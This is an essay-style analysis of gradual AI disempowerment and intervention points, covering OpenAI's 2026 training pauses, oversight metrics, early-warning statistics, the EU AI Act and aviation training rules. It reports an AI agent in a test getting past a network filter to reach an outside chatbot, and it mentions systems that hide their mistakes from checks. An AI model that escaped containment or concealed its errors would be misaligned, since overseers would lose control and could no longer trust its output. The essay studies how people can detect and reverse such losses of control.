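OpenAI found several clear moments to intervene in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response to the Hugging Face incident that summer. The company immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. Later it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run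 on hold. By then it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, could be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's own policy had committed it to pause at that threshold. This resembles Quinn's solution because OpenAI had chosen a stopping point before it knew how much it would want to continue.

In September, an AI agent in a test environment got past a network filter and contacted a public chatbot outside. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI announced another pause, didn't rule out more, and decided not to restart the training run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds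 of a decision to stop the job. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an earlier check, which would require developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

All these measures apply to jobs running on the company's own computers. A job has a beginning, an operator and a log, so somebody can refuse to start it or order it to stop. The September pause didn't affect ChatGPT or the service that OpenAI sells to other companies. If OpenAI had switched those off too, its customers would still have depended on them. The health ministry could shut down its forecasting model in seconds, but its officials would then have to set a budget without a forecast or anyone who could make one.

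Switching off an AI system would not restore skills that people have lost, provide the training that new workers missed, or simplify benefit rules so detailed that only software can apply them. Shutting a system down also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", but those delays mainly affected its own research, whereas a hospital that stopped its AI would make patients wait.

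### Agreeing that there is a fire

A warning also has to persuade people that it is time to act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) opens with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. If the students in a group had each been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only 38 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read several replications with large effects.

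His explanation is that people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so they see only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come with no clear alarm, because people could explain away every sign of it. Even experts may miss the signs. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The argument seems even stronger for a gradually growing dependence on AI, where the signs are things like a fall in hiring, which interest rates might also explain.

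The events of 2026 partly support his view. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that while OpenAI paused, Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Each company may have been right about its own models, but outsiders had little way to tell. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, and that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

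But OpenAI's threshold did work as an alarm inside the company, because people had agreed beforehand what it would mean. The company also has a rule for ambiguous warnings. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Doubt has the opposite effect at the insurer, where the next rise goes ahead unless somebody can show that the earlier ones did harm.

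### Whether society could react first

The gradual scenarios described so far assume that people go along with each step until the harm is plain. Jedlička objects that this leaves out resistance, which he thinks real societies would put up sooner. His objection is part of a broader charge of technological determinism, the view that technology advances and society merely absorbs the effects.

In his account, people respond to what they believe about a technology, and even a false belief can have large effects. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI can also bring people together to act, as beliefs about earlier machines did. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed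 to organise. Hollywood's writers have already used collective bargaining to demand limits on AI.

Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and others will resent being told what to do by a machine, which could add supporters to both sides. He also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's job protections might lessen the disruption, while China's ruling party could control both the technology and what people hear about it.

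He therefore distinguishes two kinds of singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold, such as runaway self-improvement, beyond which AI transforms everything. A social singularity is a sudden break in society, caused by people expecting that threshold, that is powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. The social singularity could come first and might even prevent the technological one, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

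Jedlička doesn't say when a social upheaval might happen. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that an AI takeover remains possible. The history he cites is better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds, and he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. An upheaval would at least create a clear moment to intervene, but its timing would depend on when people got angry enough, which could be long after the best time to stop.

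### What people have resisted so far

Local opponents of data centres usually object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are problems people notice at home. A town can reject a data centre and keep using AI that runs in the next state, and its insurer can keep raising the limit for small claims. Such opposition might still reduce dependence on AI by accident. If it makes computing scarcer and more expensive, organisations may delegate to AI more slowly, which would give people more time to notice harm.

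Other people have tried to stop the development of the most advanced models. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Condon reports that by September 2026, lawmakers and technology experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down and build better safeguards. These efforts are closer to a social singularity, because many of the people involved are responding to a danger they expect. But Jedlička accepts that the protests are still too small to halt the spread of AI. Even if they stopped companies from building more advanced models, offices would keep using the ones they already have.

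The Hollywood writers came closest to resisting dependence, because they contested the use of AI in the work itself. But a union defends people who have jobs to lose, and nobody bargains for the clerks the insurer never hired. Jedlička is right that people haven't been passive, but they have mostly opposed harm they could already see or disasters they feared. A campaign against the insurer's dependence on its software would have to succeed around the fifth rise, when the accounts show £10 million saved and no costs.

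## Detecting and reversing a slow loss of control

To stop after the fifth rise, the insurer's board would need information from outside its accounts, people able to take the work back, and some protection against rivals that carried on. No single measure provides all three.

### Testing people and organisations without AI

Once a year, a hospital could test the doctor, without her program, on scans with known answers. This would reveal a loss of skill that doesn't show in patients' results while the program makes up for it. Specialists who read scans for Britain's breast-screening programme already take regular tests on difficult cases.

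Choosing a baseline is hard. If the hospital starts testing five years after it bought the program, the doctor's first score will already reflect any skill she has lost, and a trainee who has always used the program has no score from before using it. The hospital could instead set an absolute standard, such as catching 80 per cent of the program's errors. But as the program improves, its remaining errors get harder to spot, so an old set of test scans would overstate how well the doctor can check the current program.

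Drills test whole organisations. If the health ministry prepared one forecast a year without its model, it would soon find out which staff, data and procedures it lacked. The US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could disable GPS. The Navy could restart this training fairly easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary experts and institutional knowledge. A drill can still give false comfort if staff prepare for it, or if it lasts a week and a real failure lasts six months.

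### What overrides reveal

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) proposes tracking how often people override AI, how often automated decisions are reversed, and what share of those decisions a person reviews. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an insurer's clerks review 1,000 of its software's decisions and never overrule a correct one. If they overrule only a few, the software may have made few errors, or the clerks may have missed many.

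| | Decisions the software gets wrong | Share of errors the clerks catch | Overrides | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80% | 80 | 40 |
| Later, if the software has improved | 25 | 80% | 20 | 40 |
| Later, if the clerks have stopped looking | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 |

Overrides fall from 80 to 20 in both later cases, and the last column shows which drop is good news and which is bad. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests sending human overseers examples they should flag and counting how many they miss. Airport security software does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

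A reply to the post points out that such tests mostly cover the failures people expect. They can also miss institutional causes, as when a clerk spots an error but keeps quiet for fear of liability. Planted errors would be a poor guide to a system that had learned to hide its mistakes, because the insurer can only plant kinds of error it already knows about.

### Measuring influence across a society

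Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. Hardly anyone collects such data yet. *The Agentic Economy* concludes that global public sources can show pressure towards an AI-run economy but not yet how much human control remains.

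Measures of AI use also don't show whether programmers who use AI to write all their code have lost control of their work or are simply getting more done. The forum post that raises this problem suggests interviewing the people involved to find out.

Some researchers have tried to define human power mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for such a measure. It shouldn't depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have. It should count what people can steer and exclude good luck. It should have a meaningful zero and maximum, and it should show how much power someone has lost.

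Existing measures of power are inadequate. One, called POWER, averages how well a person could do across many possible goals, so someone who is given everything regardless of what they do gets a high score. A rich citizen with no say in government could score well. Another, empowerment, measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next, but not whether they can get what they want. The forum post gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, which wouldn't make its owner very powerful.

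*AI amplified democratic backsliding* takes a more practical approach, combining 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 general indicators of democratic health. It recommends watching for small early triggers, because damage to democracy may be harder to reverse than in the past. An index like this could direct attention to vulnerable countries. But if all 117 indicators counted equally, the general ones would make up three quarters of the score, and a country could look safe because its courts had been strong before AI arrived.

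### Early-warning statistics

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Suppose x is how far a system is from its normal state in a given year, and a is the share of that distance left a year later:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + new shocks

When a is 0.5, half of a shock is gone after a year. When a is 0.9, it takes between six and seven years. Each year then resembles the one before it more closely, and the swings get wider, because the variance of x is

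variance of x = (variance of new shocks)/(1 − a²)

An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this variance about four times as large. A researcher could watch for these changes without knowing their cause. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects occur.

The best evidence comes from ecology. Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan and saw warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. They measured the lake frequently and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Researchers studying society have no second society without AI for comparison, and many social statistics appear only once a year. If the true value of *a* were 0.5, an estimate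 from ten yearly figures could be off by about 0.5 either way, so a researcher couldn't tell a healthy system from one about to tip.

The method also requires conditions to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model of cognitive decline, AI could pass the threshold long before people's knowledge responded, which would leave little time for a warning to appear. Some abrupt changes don't involve this kind of tipping point. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no evidence of slower recovery before major stock-market crashes, although prices became more variable. A steady loss of human influence would also have no tipping point to detect.

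*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how long different safeguards would delay an irreversible loss of institutional capacity. It assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, enough to halve it in about eight years. But some of the research it cites for this figure reports skill losses of 10 to 15 per cent a month, enough to halve skill in four to seven months. Its forecasts are therefore useful for comparing safeguards, but not for predicting when the loss would become irreversible.

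### Software that makes people think first

In the Turkish school experiment, a chatbot that gave hints prevented some of the harm to learning that an ordinary chatbot caused. Designers have since tried similar ideas with adults at work.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 people write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group got extra panels before the AI wrote a draft, with questions about the reader, the brief's purpose and how to divide up the task. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary chatbot.

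| | With panels on first brief | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for second brief, out of 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled topic of first brief three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled topic of second brief three days later | 54% | 38% |

The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take an average writer from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The advantage was still 0.21 on the second brief, when the panels were no longer available. An AI did the main scoring and agreed only moderately with human raters, but the humans found a larger benefit on the 107 briefs that both scored. The evidence on memory is weaker because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey.

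Both groups used AI throughout, so the experiment shows that people learned to direct AI better. It doesn't show that they could write a better brief alone or catch more of the AI's errors. Kewenig and colleagues cite another study that comes closer to testing what people can do without AI. Students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a chatbot did no better at first but gained most on a later task without it.

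People may not choose such tools. Participants who had the panels rated the AI less helpful and felt less in control, even though their briefs were better. On the second brief, 40 per cent of all participants pasted in much of the task description as their prompt, despite a bonus for the best work. An employer or school would probably have to make the panels the default, and even then users could open a different chatbot.

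Tools for reflecting on one's own AI use depend even more on motivation. *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026) presents a free questionnaire that scores people from 0 to 100 on how much they offload to AI in reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. Ul Alam says there is no evidence yet that the scores are reliable or valid. The paper also describes the Offloading Score, which uses activity logs to estimate how much effort a person has handed over to AI. Its developers tested it on 40 programmers. Logs don't rely on people's memory of their habits, but an employer could use them for surveillance.

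In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue that people seldom notice gradual changes in their own thinking, because talking to an AI makes them more confident without making them better informed. The paper recommends fixed rules that apply even when nothing feels wrong. For example, the man who asks a chatbot about his sister could decide to stop and ask for the strongest argument on her side whenever he catches himself rephrasing the same question. He could also wait a day before sending anything he can't take back. The rules are sensible and take little effort, but the paper doesn't test whether they work.

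### Authority that expires

An institution can set limits before knowing how tempting it will be to exceed them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. On the insurer's appeals panel, such a rule might require any group that settles an appeal to include a person. But AI can still control the agenda. If software decides which appeals reach the panel, even an all-human panel will never see the ones the software filters out.

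A limit can also be set to expire. Suppose the insurer's limit for automatic settlement fell back to £200 every January unless the board voted to renew the higher limit after seeing how many planted errors the clerks had caught. Anyone who wanted to keep the higher limit would have to show that the clerks could still check the software.

Legislatures have long put expiry dates on powers, with mixed results. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, a power to collect business records, lapsed in 2020 after several renewals. Renewal can become automatic, as it does when people click through a coding agent's permission requests. Letting an AI's authority expire is also impractical if nobody can do the work without AI. The health ministry would have to renew its model's authority every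 year until it had trained new forecasters.

Protected training posts would help with that. The insurer could reserve 5 per cent of small claims for junior clerks to settle by hand, which would train future auditors and provide a sample to compare with the software's results. As with simulated practice, the obstacle is cost. Governments can share the cost through a levy, but employers may not spend the money as intended. Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy on large employers in 2017. New apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter in the following academic year, and employers used much of the money to train existing staff.

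Kulveit and colleagues propose broader remedies. Governments could restrict AI's ownership of assets, require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Governments could also make democratic processes faster and more representative, and require AI systems to produce laws and other outputs that people can understand. Citizens might have AI delegates to argue for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They also call for research into aligning whole societies of people and AI systems, but admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of what success would look like.

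### What the EU's oversight law covers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide on public benefits. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's annotated text of the main rule, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), override their output and stop them. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

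These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act to delay them, took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing the technical standards. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards.

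Even then, the law will only partly cover slow dependence. Article 14 gives overseers a way to intervene but doesn't require anyone to keep their skills. The duty in Article 26 is more promising, because a regulator could argue that an office whose last expert has retired no longer has a competent overseer. But Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance, not the settling of claims, and it probably doesn't cover the ministry's forecasts either. The doctor's program would probably count as a medical product, so the 2028 date would apply to it.

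Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, although the bias also depends on how the deployer organises the work. The duty would be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. During drafting, the European Parliament warned that people who rely on AI miss chances to "refine their skills", but Laux and Ruschemeier note that the final recitals no longer mention this problem.

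Data-protection law may do more to prevent rubber-stamping. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a company can't avoid the rule just by having a person approve whatever the software recommends.

### Competition and the example of aviation

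The main objection to all these measures, that organisations that keep people involved will lose to competitors that don't, isn't always true. The panels in the writing experiment took 11 minutes once and led to better work afterwards. But drills and training posts cost money every year, and their benefits may not appear for decades. If they add 2 per cent to the insurer's costs and it makes a 3 per cent profit, it can't keep paying for them for long if its rivals don't. If every insurer has to pay for them, prices rise a little and none loses business to another.

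Airlines work under shared rules of this kind, which preserve pilots' skills without banning the autopilot. Autopilots fly most of a typical flight, and an airline would gain few passengers by advertising that its pilots practise without one. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, Congress ordered better training. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to recover from a full stall. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, although a simulator counts.

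Rules about manual flying don't guarantee that pilots get enough practice. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Such rules may also protect the wrong skill, because automation seems to harm pilots' ability to diagnose failures more than their ability to fly by hand. Accidents have become rarer over the decades, but aircraft and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much manual practice contributed.

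Under a comparable rule in medicine, doctors who read mammograms in the United States must interpret at least 960 every two years to remain qualified, and no clinic can gain an advantage by ignoring the rule. A regulator could require these doctors to read some of those scans before seeing the AI's result.

Aviation has advantages that most uses of AI lack. A crash is sudden and public, investigators can usually find the cause, and pilots need a licence that an authority can withdraw. When an insurer uses AI to assess claims, customers whose claims are rejected may never learn that a skilled clerk would have paid them.

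Shared rules also need someone to enforce them on every competitor. A country can refuse entry to foreign airlines that don't meet international safety standards, and could refuse to license foreign insurers that lack competent auditors. It has no such power over a rival's army or an AI laboratory abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.
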